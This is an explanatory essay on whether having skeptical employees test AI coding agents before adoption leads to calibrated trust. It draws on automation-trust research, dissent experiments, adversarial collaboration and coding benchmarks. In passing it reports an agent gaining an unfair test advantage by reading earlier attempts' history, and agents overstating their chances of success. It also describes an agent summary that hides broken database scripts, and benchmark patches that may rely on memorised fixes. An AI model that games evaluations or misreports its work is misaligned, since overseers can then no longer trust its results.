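# Having Skeptics Test AI Agents Before Adoption, and Whether This Calibrates Trust

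## What the practice is and what calibrated trust means

Having skeptics test an AI agent before adoption means that an organization asks employees who doubt the agent to find out where it fails on the organization's own systems, before their colleagues start to rely on it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step work with tools, such as editing code or changing customer records. A skeptic is an employee who, before any testing, sincerely doubts that the agent is good enough for the work. The practice has no settled name. It appears mostly in advice on pilots, the limited trials before a wider rollout, and most of that advice concerns software teams, where agents are already common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes that 31% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey reported using AI agents, as did 59% in a smaller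 follow-up in April 2026.

Supporters of the practice expect it to uncover failures that a vendor's demonstration would not. They also expect the testers, and later their colleagues, to end up trusting the agent about as much as it deserves. This second expectation is about how people change their minds, and it needs separate evidence.

### Two engineers and a coding agent

In a hypothetical but typical case, a company wants to introduce a coding agent, and two engineers object because an earlier tool they tried called functions that did not exist. Their manager gives them two weeks and a copy of the company's code repository, and asks them to find out where the new agent fails.

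The engineers then run a local trial, which is a test on the organization's own code, data, tools and past tasks. They give the agent tasks that colleagues finished months ago, so they can compare its work with a known good answer. They deliberately include work it is likely to get wrong, such as changes to the old billing module, tickets with vague instructions, and changes that touch several services at once. After two weeks they write a failure record, which lists the kinds of task that fail, how often they fail, and what the failure looks like. They find that the agent easily fixes small bugs in well-tested modules. But when a change alters the database, it writes scripts that run on the empty test database and break on real customer data, and its summary gives no sign of a problem. The team then decides which of the agent's work to accept after ordinary review, which to check line by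 line, and which tasks not to give it.

The skeptics who suit this job are engineers who think the agent does bad work, because theirs is the only doubt a test can answer. Peter Bell, who runs a community for engineering leaders, described three kinds of resistance on a podcast from Voltage Control, a facilitation company. Some engineers tried an early model, found it poor and have not gone back. Others accept that agents work but do not want to spend their days supervising them. A third group objects to AI on ethical or environmental grounds. The job also differs from formal red teaming, in which assigned testers attack a system to expose harms or security flaws within a set scope. The two engineers want to know whether ordinary work comes out right.

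### Whom to pilot with

The most direct recommendation comes from MPT Solutions' *Getting Your Own Team to Actually Use the Agent You Built*, a practitioner's article that tells managers to give the pilot to the two engineers who rolled their eyes at the kickoff. It argues that enthusiasts will adopt anything, so their approval carries little information, while doubters find the failures on the first day. It also claims that if the doubters are won over, the middle 60% of the team will follow. The article warns of pilot groups that report 98% adoption in organizations where adoption later settles at 14%. It gives no source for those figures, and the rest draws mainly on the author's experience running a personal agent system.

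Bell similarly tells engineers who say AI code is no good to "review all of it and tell us how bad it sucks". This keeps bad code from shipping and gives the team precise complaints it can use to improve the agent's instructions and the automatic checks around it. This is continuing review rather than a test before adoption. *Why AI Skeptics Matter More Than Early Adopters*, by Armaşu (2026) of the consultancy Xebia, compares pushing past resistance to silencing a warning light on a dashboard. *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, by Charity Majors (2026), argues that enthusiasts and skeptics both face a real threat.

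GitHub's *Playbook series* (Nigh, 2025) instead recommends piloting company-wide tools with enthusiastic "AI advocates", who tolerate the rough edges of new technology and still give useful feedback. For a tool that one department will use, it recommends the people who will work with it daily, whatever they think of it. It advises running pilots for two to four weeks against measures of success that the company sets beforehand. The World Economic Forum (2026) would also make enthusiasts the champions who pilot a tool and document its value, and suggests that people who are merely curious probe its accuracy and limits in low-stakes sessions. *Pilot teams (2-3 teams)*, from the software consultancy VirtusLab, goes further and warns against choosing pilot teams to represent the organization. It says a pilot is unlikely to yield a success that the company can show to others if the team's lead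 is a doubter, its code is old and awkward, and nobody on it is pushing for the tool.

Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of a pilot. A manager who needs a success story to justify expansion should avoid the skeptical team with the legacy code, but should start with that team if the goal is to learn what the agent does to legacy code. Nigh wants a pilot to answer questions about both value and risk, which may be too much to ask of one group of volunteers. But all of this is advice, some of it from firms that sell AI tools or consulting, and none of it is backed by a comparison of pilots run by skeptics with pilots run by enthusiasts.

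No known study has tested the whole practice. Doing so would require following organizations in which skeptics tested an agent first, recording what the testers and their colleagues later accepted from it, and comparing them with organizations that did something else. The case for the practice rests on research into its parts, and much of that research is about people other than employees and machines other than AI agents.

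### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several problems in how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, much of which they traced to false alarms. They used abuse to mean designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how it affects people's performance.

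Seven years later, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* distinguished trust from reliance in a way that most later work follows. Trust is an attitude, the expectation under uncertainty that automation will help a person reach their goals, while reliance is behavior. The paper gives examples of both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship was off course for 24 hours before running aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

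Trust in an AI agent is a person's expectation that it will do a task correctly, and reliance is whether the person accepts, checks or refuses its work. Overreliance means accepting work that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or avoiding work that would have been right. The two engineers could change their opinion of the agent without changing what they do with its output, or the reverse, because trust is only one influence on reliance. Time pressure, workload and self-confidence also affect it, so people can rely on an agent without trusting it much. Half of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

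Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is. Lee and See add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. When it is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. For agents, specificity may be the more important of the two. An engineer who expects an agent to succeed 80% of the time on every task could be right about the average and still expect too little on small bug fixes and far too much on database changes. Calibrated trust therefore has to match the agent's reliability on the kind of task at hand.

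### Caution and discernment

How much a person trusts an agent is separate from how well they can tell its good work from its bad work. For example, an agent produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three teams decide which to accept. Team A accepts all of them, Team B accepts a random half, and Team C reads them and accepts 80.

| Team | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted work that is right |
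|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80% |
| B | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 80% |
| C | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 95% |

Team B is more cautious than Team A but no more discerning. Like Team A, it accepts good and bad outputs at equal rates, so the work it accepts is just as error-prone. It lets in half as many errors as Team A, but it also rejects 40 good outputs. Leaving aside the effort of checking, Team B does better than Team A only if accepting an error does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a good output. Team C does better than Team B however much harm each kind of mistake does.

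Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives this a standard form. Here the signal is an error. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that a checker catches, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that the checker rejects. Sensitivity, or discernment, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Team B, with both rates at 50%, scores 0. Team C catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of good work, so its score is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. (Team A catches nothing and rejects nothing, and z has no finite value at zero, so analysts have to apply a small correction before they can use the formula.) A second quantity, the criterion, describes how readily the checker rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026),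 a paper on testing how well people work with AI, treats overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. It adds a warning that applies directly to skeptics: a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. If the manager credits the two engineers only for failures found, they have no reason to notice the work that the agent gets right.

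Experimental evidence fits the idea that changing how much people trust an AI reduces either overreliance or underreliance while increasing the other. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports a study in which people made decisions with an AI assistant and rated their trust in it throughout. Higher trust went with more overreliance (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task) and lower trust with more underreliance (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations were calculated from interactions grouped by trust level, so they can overstate how well trust predicts a single decision. Still, the direction is clear enough to show that making people warier is not in itself an improvement.

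Skeptics are not necessarily better at spotting errors either. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may adjust better to what a system can and cannot do, though they say this needs more study. The result comes from one condition of one old laboratory experiment, but it is a reason to measure how well skeptics tell correct output from errors instead of assuming they do it well.

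### Scoring predictions with the Brier score

Accepting or rejecting finished work is one test of judgment. Predicting, before the agent starts, whether it will succeed is another, and it comes closer to measuring trust itself. The usual measure is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. For each task a person states a probability p of success. The outcome o is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The score is the average squared gap over all N tasks:

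Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks. An enthusiast who forecasts 100% every time scores 0.20. A doubter who forecasts 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who knows the average and forecasts 80% every time scores 0.16. Suppose an engineer can also sort the tasks in advance as well as Team C sorts outputs. The engineer forecasts 95% for 80 tasks, of which 76 succeed, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 succeed. These forecasts score 0.07.

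A forecaster who answers 80% for every task is perfectly calibrated on average if 80% of the tasks succeed, but has no idea which ones need watching. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about an agent's own confidence scores. In its example, a coding agent reviews code changes and gives 90% confidence to predictions that are correct only 55% of the time. A team can rescale the scores to match the true rates on average and still not learn which predictions to believe. Inaccurate percentages do less harm when the ranking is good, because the team can still accept the most confident half of the predictions and send the rest to human reviewers. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and poor ranking. Some papers, including *Defining AI Agents* (2026), subtract it from 1 so that higher is better, so a reader comparing scores across papers has to check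 which version each one uses.

The two engineers could apply this with little effort by writing down, before each run, the probability that the agent will succeed. If their scores on fresh tasks improve from the first week to the second, they have probably learned something about the agent. They would need to allow for easier tasks in the second week, for instance by comparing each week's score with the score they would have got by forecasting that week's success rate for every task.

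Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate their chances before, during and after a task, and found overconfidence at every stage. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. An agent that predicted 77% every time at that success rate would have a Brier score of about 0.47, where lower is better, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The agents were best calibrated when the researchers told them to treat the assessment as a search for bugs. That finding is about how models respond to a prompt, so it isn't evidence about human skeptics.

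### How people extend trust in late 2026

If developers matched their trust to the task, the autonomy they give an agent should vary considerably with the task. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who already used coding agents. For each of 11 activities, such as testing, documentation or planning, respondents rated the autonomy they gave their agents from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, differences between activities accounted for 2.1%, and neither accounted for the remaining 70.3%.

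This suggests, but doesn't prove, that trust depends more on the person than on the task. Some of the unexplained variation may come from developers who do adjust their trust from one activity to another, each in their own way. "Testing" also covers both easy and hard work, and respondents used different agents on different code. Most importantly, the researchers did not measure whether anyone's agent did the work correctly, so they could not say whose ratings were too high.

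Wu and colleagues also asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without close review, including running destructive commands, reading passwords and other secrets, and connecting to the internet. Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues call this a reported habit and not a mistake, since approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. Still, developers who reviewed code carefully did not reliably review actions carefully, and engineers who spend two weeks studying the code an agent writes may learn little about the commands it runs.

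Knowing about problems with agents was not associated with closer checking either. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. A single survey cannot show whether the awareness or the habit came first, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a list of failures makes people careful.

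People's confidence in their own checking is a poor guide to what they checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 accounts, collected in 2025, in which researchers who write code described one task they had given to an AI tool. Just over half mentioned running the code as a check, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described, but it correlated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

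Companies, meanwhile, report less trust in AI agents. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that this share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August in surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. The figure covers only respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, and it combines two answers. In August, 32% already let agents make certain low-risk changes to live systems based on automated evaluation alone, with no human review, and another 24% were building toward this within a year. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members, with 140 respondents in August. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the share also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%.

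July may also be a flattering starting point for the comparison. *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), Machine Learning Times' reprint of a July 23 VentureBeat article, gave the share as two-thirds of 157 enterprises. That count may include organizations with no autonomous agents, and if they are included, the August figure is 47%. By either count, the survey measures planned and actual reliance and doesn't show whether the companies that became more cautious were the ones whose agents fail. They do have some reason for caution, since 61% of August respondents whose organizations test agents or other AI features before release reported at least one in the previous year that passed the internal tests and then failed in front of a customer.

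## Who should test: sincere doubters, assigned critics or enthusiasts

Having doubters test an agent first makes sense only if testers' existing beliefs about it affect what they find. They probably do, because nobody can test an agent on everything. Testers choose which tasks to try, how closely to read the results and when to stop, and their beliefs can influence each choice.

### How opinions steer a search

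People who test a hypothesis tend to examine cases they expect to confirm it and neglect those most likely to disprove it, which *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) calls a positive test strategy. It is closely related to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. An enthusiast who thinks the agent can handle the company's tickets will tend to try tickets they expect it to manage, while a skeptic will tend to try ones they expect to defeat it. The skeptic is no more objective, but the same habit leads them toward the agent's failures.

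People's hopes also affect when they stop testing. Decision Science News' *When to Stop Information Search?* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a strip of paper that supposedly tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency. Some believed the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others believed it would do so if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed color, and people who hoped to see green waited much longer before accepting the result. An enthusiast whose agent fails may similarly reword the instructions and rerun the task until it works, while a skeptic may stop at the first failure.

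The closest evidence that doubters search differently comes from *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002). In this task, people see one side of each of four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule of the form "if p, then q". Only the cards showing p and not-q can break the rule, and most people overlook not-q, so only about 20% solve the puzzle in a typical study. For a coding agent, the rule might be "if the agent reports success, the change works". To test it, engineers would have to check whether the changes reported as successful work, and whether the agent reported success on any broken changes. Checking what the agent reported about working changes could not show that the rule is false.

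Dawson and colleagues compared people who wanted a rule to be false with people who did not. In their first study, 44 students tested a rule linking an emotional trait to early death. Among those who had just learned they had the trait, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% of the others. In the second study, with 80 students, 52% of those testing a negative stereotype about their own group chose correctly, compared with 16% of everyone else. Students testing a positive stereotype about their own group did no better than the rest, so familiarity with the group does not explain the gap.

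These students had a personal reason to hope the rule was false, whereas an engineer can doubt an agent without minding if it works. The successful students looked in the right place because they wanted to reject the claim, and Dawson and colleagues do not suggest that they had become better at logic. A skeptic may therefore search well on tasks where they don't want the agent to succeed, but no better than anyone else on tasks they don't care about.

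Professional software testing has a similar problem. A specification-consistent test checks that a program does what its specification describes, for example that a booking form accepts a valid date. An inconsistent test checks something the specification leaves out, such as what happens when the connection drops during a booking. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined an original experiment with three replications and found that testers designed relatively more of the consistent kind, especially when short of time. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, links confirmation bias in testing to more defects in finished products. Language models may have the same bias. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence of it in tests designed by GPT-4, a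 model now several generations old.

Teams can also counter one-sided testing without skeptics. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, interviewed 12 testers and concluded that experience encourages people to look for failures. They suggest dividing the work among testers with different perspectives. In one experiment that *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* cites, instructing people to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis reduced one-sided reasoning from 50% to 27.5%. A manager with no skeptics on the team could at least give the enthusiasts that instruction.

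### Experiments on real and role-played dissent

If a team has no doubters, a manager can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a position whether or not they disagree with it. In two experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. She describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

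In the first experiment, participants in groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. All of them favored a low award. The messages they read were scripted so that the other members either all agreed with them or included one who argued for a high award. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed that the dissenter was sincere, and others believed that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their initial position.

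Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of solutions people came up with for a management problem. An accomplice typed the same dissenting comments in every condition, as a sincere dissenter in one and as a devil's advocate in the others. The advocate's real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of the assigned argument, or known to match it. Only sincere dissent led participants to produce more solutions and more creative ones. Even the advocate known to believe the argument had no significant effect.

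Nemeth's two experiments measured thoughts and ideas, which may not lead to better decisions. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) measured which information people sought, which is closer to what a tester does. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations into groups of three. In some groups all three members favored the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from favoring information that supported their preferred option, partly because of differences in confidence.

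Only one of these lines of research checked decisions against a known right answer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. One candidate was clearly the best, but each student received only part of the information, which made the other three look better. A group could find the best pilot only by pooling what its members knew. The researchers formed groups according to the members' initial preferences, so the disagreement was real.

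| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All members had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available information, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54%. Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer, although that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). It helped much more when one member was right. These findings support mixed teams more than teams of doubters. If two engineers both expect the agent to fail, they already agree, and groups whose members shared a wrong opinion did worst in this experiment.

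Assigned critics can still be useful. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, cited in De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Nemeth's main comparison was between a devil's advocate and a sincere dissenter, so an assigned critic could be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. Sincere dissent has drawbacks too. According to Rice Business, a study of senior managers linked strategic disagreement to worse decisions and weaker company performance, partly because it damaged relationships and the two sides stopped listening to each other.

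### From group discussions to testing an agent

None of these experiments tested software or AI. They support having skeptics test agents only if several further claims are also true, and the evidence for those claims is uneven.

People who doubt an agent may test it with harder or more revealing tasks. The card puzzle supports this only by analogy, and nobody has compared the tasks that skeptics and enthusiasts choose when testing an agent.

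Doubters must also be able to recognize failures, and attitude may make little difference to this. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested whether people with positive attitudes toward AI were better at telling AI writing from human writing, and found no consistent relationship. But spotting AI-written text is a different skill from spotting a faulty database script.

The advice also assumes that sincerity matters in testing as it does in discussion, which seems to be its weakest assumption. Nemeth studied what listeners think when somebody disagrees with them, whereas a tester can show colleagues a failure they can reproduce themselves. Code that breaks on customer data breaks whether a skeptic, an enthusiast or a devil's advocate found the problem. Sincerity could still matter if it makes testers search longer, or if a respected engineer's change of mind influences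 others. But the experiments on dissent did not measure how hard the dissenter worked, and in Nemeth's studies the dissenter was following a script.

When a manager asks a skeptic to test an agent, the doubt is real but the role is assigned. In Nemeth's second experiment, asking a sincere dissenter to play devil's advocate removed the benefit of the dissent. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't argue with someone who is playing a role. However, in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied whether groups of three kept putting money into a losing option over several decisions. This tendency was weaker in groups whose members really disagreed and which also assigned one member to be devil's advocate.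 So a formal role does not always cancel the value of real disagreement, and it may help a group use it.

The wording of the assignment may decide which of these results applies. If a manager asks a skeptic to "make the case against the agent", the skeptic becomes a devil's advocate, and colleagues can discount the criticism as part of the job. Asking the same person to find out which database changes the agent gets wrong leaves room for a favorable or unfavorable answer. Nemeth also praises Finchwood Capital, an investment firm whose staff spend several days writing a memo on why a decision they have just made is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth calls this about as close to real dissent as a procedure can get. If so, effort and scrutiny can partly replace sincerity, and a team of enthusiasts could try the same exercise before adopting an agent.

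### Whether expertise protects against wrong advice

Skeptical engineers often know the system well, and this knowledge might protect them from accepting the agent's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups studied a short guide to effective praise, then judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. In some rounds they worked alone, and in others they saw a verdict from GPT-4, with or without an explanation. The researchers chose the tasks so that the AI was right 80% of the time. The table shows the average share of wrong judgments with no AI and with the AI's verdict but no explanation.

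| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the AI got wrong, no verdict shown | 52% | 54% |
| Tasks the AI got wrong, verdict shown | 66% | 76% |
| Tasks the AI got right, no verdict shown | 25% | 22% |
| Tasks the AI got right, verdict shown | 21% | 13% |

The tutors resisted wrong advice more often than the online participants did, but they also rejected more of the right advice. Both groups had a discernment (d′) of about 0.4. This figure is rough because it comes from group averages, but it suggests the tutors were warier of the AI without being better at telling when it was wrong. With the verdict shown, the tutors judged 70% of tasks correctly and the online participants 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups would have done better by accepting every verdict.

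Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were skeptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. But the tutors were no more accurate than the online participants when they worked alone, so they probably weren't experts at this task. They were also much younger, averaging 22 years old against 39. An engineer who has maintained a billing module for years may have knowledge that the tutors lacked. The study can't show whether such knowledge protects people, though it does show that a job title is weak evidence of having it. Before relying on an engineer's verdicts, a manager could ask the engineer to judge some finished changes of known quality without the agent's summary.

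### Skeptics who want the agent to fail

The main objection to skeptical testers is that they may not test fairly. Some fear for their jobs. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), one respondent worried that generative AI "may replace jobs". Others object to AI on principle. Even without being dishonest, people like this might give the agent vague instructions, withhold documentation that a new colleague would receive, or count a harmless difference in style as a failure. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that people reading arguments about gun control and affirmative action argued against the ones they disliked and uncritically accepted the ones they liked. A skeptic testing an agent could likewise search its successes for hidden flaws but accept its apparent failures without question.

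Still, if the card puzzle is a guide, wanting the agent to fail might make a skeptic better at finding failures. The same motive becomes a problem when the skeptic also decides how to set up the agent, what counts as a failure and what the results mean. Enthusiasts are biased in the agent's favor, so replacing one group with the other doesn't remove the bias.

Psychologists have a method for this situation called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together. Daniel Kahneman, who did much to popularize it, published a set of rules with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig in 2001. Each side says in advance which results would change its mind, at least partly, and how it would interpret results it does not expect. A neutral arbiter records the answers so that nobody can misremember them later.

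A skeptic and an enthusiast who disagree about a coding agent could follow these steps:

1. They turn the disagreement into a claim they can test. "The agent can't be trusted with our database" might become "the agent will fail on more than half of our past database changes".
2. They agree on the tasks, for example 30 past changes, before either of them has seen the agent attempt any.
3. They agree on the version of the agent, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. Each writes a set of instructions, and the agent does every task once with each set.
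4. They define success, for example that the change runs correctly on a copy of real customer data. A colleague who doesn't know whose instructions the agent used does the scoring.
5. Each writes down a prediction and the result that would change their mind. The skeptic might accept the agent for this work if it succeeds on 27 of the 30 tasks, and the enthusiast might give up on it below 18.
6. They write the failure record together, including anything they still disagree about.

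Running every task with both the enthusiast's and the skeptic's instructions addresses the complaint that skeptics use the agent badly. If the agent succeeds on 26 tasks with the enthusiast's instructions and 14 with the skeptic's, the result depends heavily on how people use it, and the higher figure would be a poor forecast for colleagues who write instructions the way the skeptic does. The arbiter should have no stake in the outcome, much as formal red teams try to stay independent of the people who built the system.

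One of the method's early successes in psychology involved this kind of difference. In the 1980s Miriam Erez had found that people performed better when they helped to set their own goals, while Gary Latham had found that assigned goals worked about as well. They designed joint experiments with Edwin Locke as mediator and published them in 1988. Much of the disagreement came from how their experimenters had assigned the goals. Latham's had explained the reasons for a goal, while Erez's had only told people what it was.

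Later collaborations had mixed results. Kahneman and Hertwig worked with Mellers as arbiter on a dispute about errors in judging probability, but still interpreted the data differently afterward. In 2023 Kahneman, Mellers and Matthew Killingsworth resolved a conflict between one earlier finding that happiness stops rising above a certain income and another that it keeps rising. They found that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. The results of a large project on two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in 2025, challenged both theories, but supporters of each kept defending it.

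Adversarial collaboration thus seems better at finding out why two people disagree than at getting either to concede. That may be enough for a team that needs a record of failures that both sides accept as fair. But it takes time, and the researchers in these disputes had far more of it than two engineers with a two-week trial. A team in a hurry could keep only the step where each person says what result would change their mind. An engineer who objects to AI on ethical grounds may answer that no result would, and the manager can then choose a different tester before the trial begins.

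## Testing on the organization's own systems, compared with vendor benchmarks

An organization can test an agent on its own systems or rely on a vendor benchmark, which is a score the seller publishes for the agent's performance on a standard set of tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, writes that AI labs promote new models with coding benchmark scores and that companies use the same scores to choose their tools. A local trial takes more effort, but it tests the agent on the kind of work employees would give it.

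### Running a local trial

The two engineers in the earlier example can find finished tasks in the company's ticket history, which also shows any repairs the work later needed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recommends that teams building an agent start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A company measuring how often an agent fails will usually need more tasks, and can't draw them only from failures.

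Old tickets are hard to use as tests because the people who did the work often knew things that nobody wrote down. By Anthropic's rule, two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt succeeded. The engineers can also run the accepted human solution through their own checks, and if it fails, the checks are wrong. They may still want to include some vague tickets, since colleagues will keep writing them, but they should agree beforehand on what counts as a good response, such as asking a question.

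*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) paired each code change with a later change that repaired a defect, then ran an agent's version of the first change against the tests for both. The two engineers could likewise pick past changes that colleagues had to fix weeks later and see whether the agent leaves the same defect.

Next, the testers rebuild the system as it stood before each task, including the code, the database structure and the versions of other software it used. They also have to remove the repository's later history, because it contains the solution. Each attempt should start from a fresh copy, because Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the change history left by earlier attempts.

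The agent should be tested with the same model version, tools, documents, instructions and permissions it would have in daily use. In *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Orosz (2026) describes a European software company whose standard GitHub Copilot setup used a ten-month-old model. Many of its developers did not know whether they could change the model. A trial of the newest model would have poorly predicted what those developers would get from Copilot.

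The engineers then run each task several times, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. They score the results without knowing which tool or person produced them. It helps to include the solutions that colleagues wrote when the tasks first came up. The evaluation organization METR (2026) did this with maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones, although their projects had already adopted all of them. Without the human changes for comparison, METR would have blamed the agents for rejections that came from disagreement among reviewers.

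Automatic tests can determine whether an agent's code works, and people can judge the rest. METR (2025) used a checklist of five faults: missing or incorrect core functionality, inadequate tests, missing or incorrect documentation, formatting problems, and other poor code. A change passed only if it had none of them. Anthropic advises testers to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, testers would check whether the reservation exists in the database.

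After scoring, the engineers read the full logs of the failed attempts, because some failures will turn out to be the testers' fault. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found faulty tasks and grading that rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991. With the bugs fixed and fewer restrictions on the agent's software, the model scored 95%. Skeptics have particular reason to check for such errors, because they may accept apparent failures too readily. According to Anthropic, a task is usually broken if a top model fails it on every one of many attempts.

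The logs also show where an attempt went wrong, often long before anyone could have noticed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks by models from 2025. In half of them, the agent had made the decisive mistake by step 7, but the first visible sign came around step 16. The failure record should therefore give the mistake as well as the symptom, and explain how a colleague could have spotted the problem.

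### What a benchmark score leaves out

Benchmarks for coding agents resemble a local trial run on somebody else's code. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best known, has 500 tasks taken from problems that users reported in popular open-source Python projects. The agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and the benchmark's software runs the project's tests. The patch passes if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still do.

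Some benchmarks measure even this badly. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company dropped the benchmark because it has flawed tests and its tasks have leaked into training data. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, in February, but in July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent passed 97.3% of the tasks on a benchmark for repairing security flaws, but warns that the agent may have memorized published repairs and that a patch could pass by stopping one known crash without fixing the underlying flaw.

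A benchmark without these faults would still omit much of what makes a patch usable in a particular company. Local conventions are the best-studied example. METR asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human work. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than on the tests. Some rejected patches were badly written or did not follow the project's standards, while others broke other code or did not solve the reported problem.

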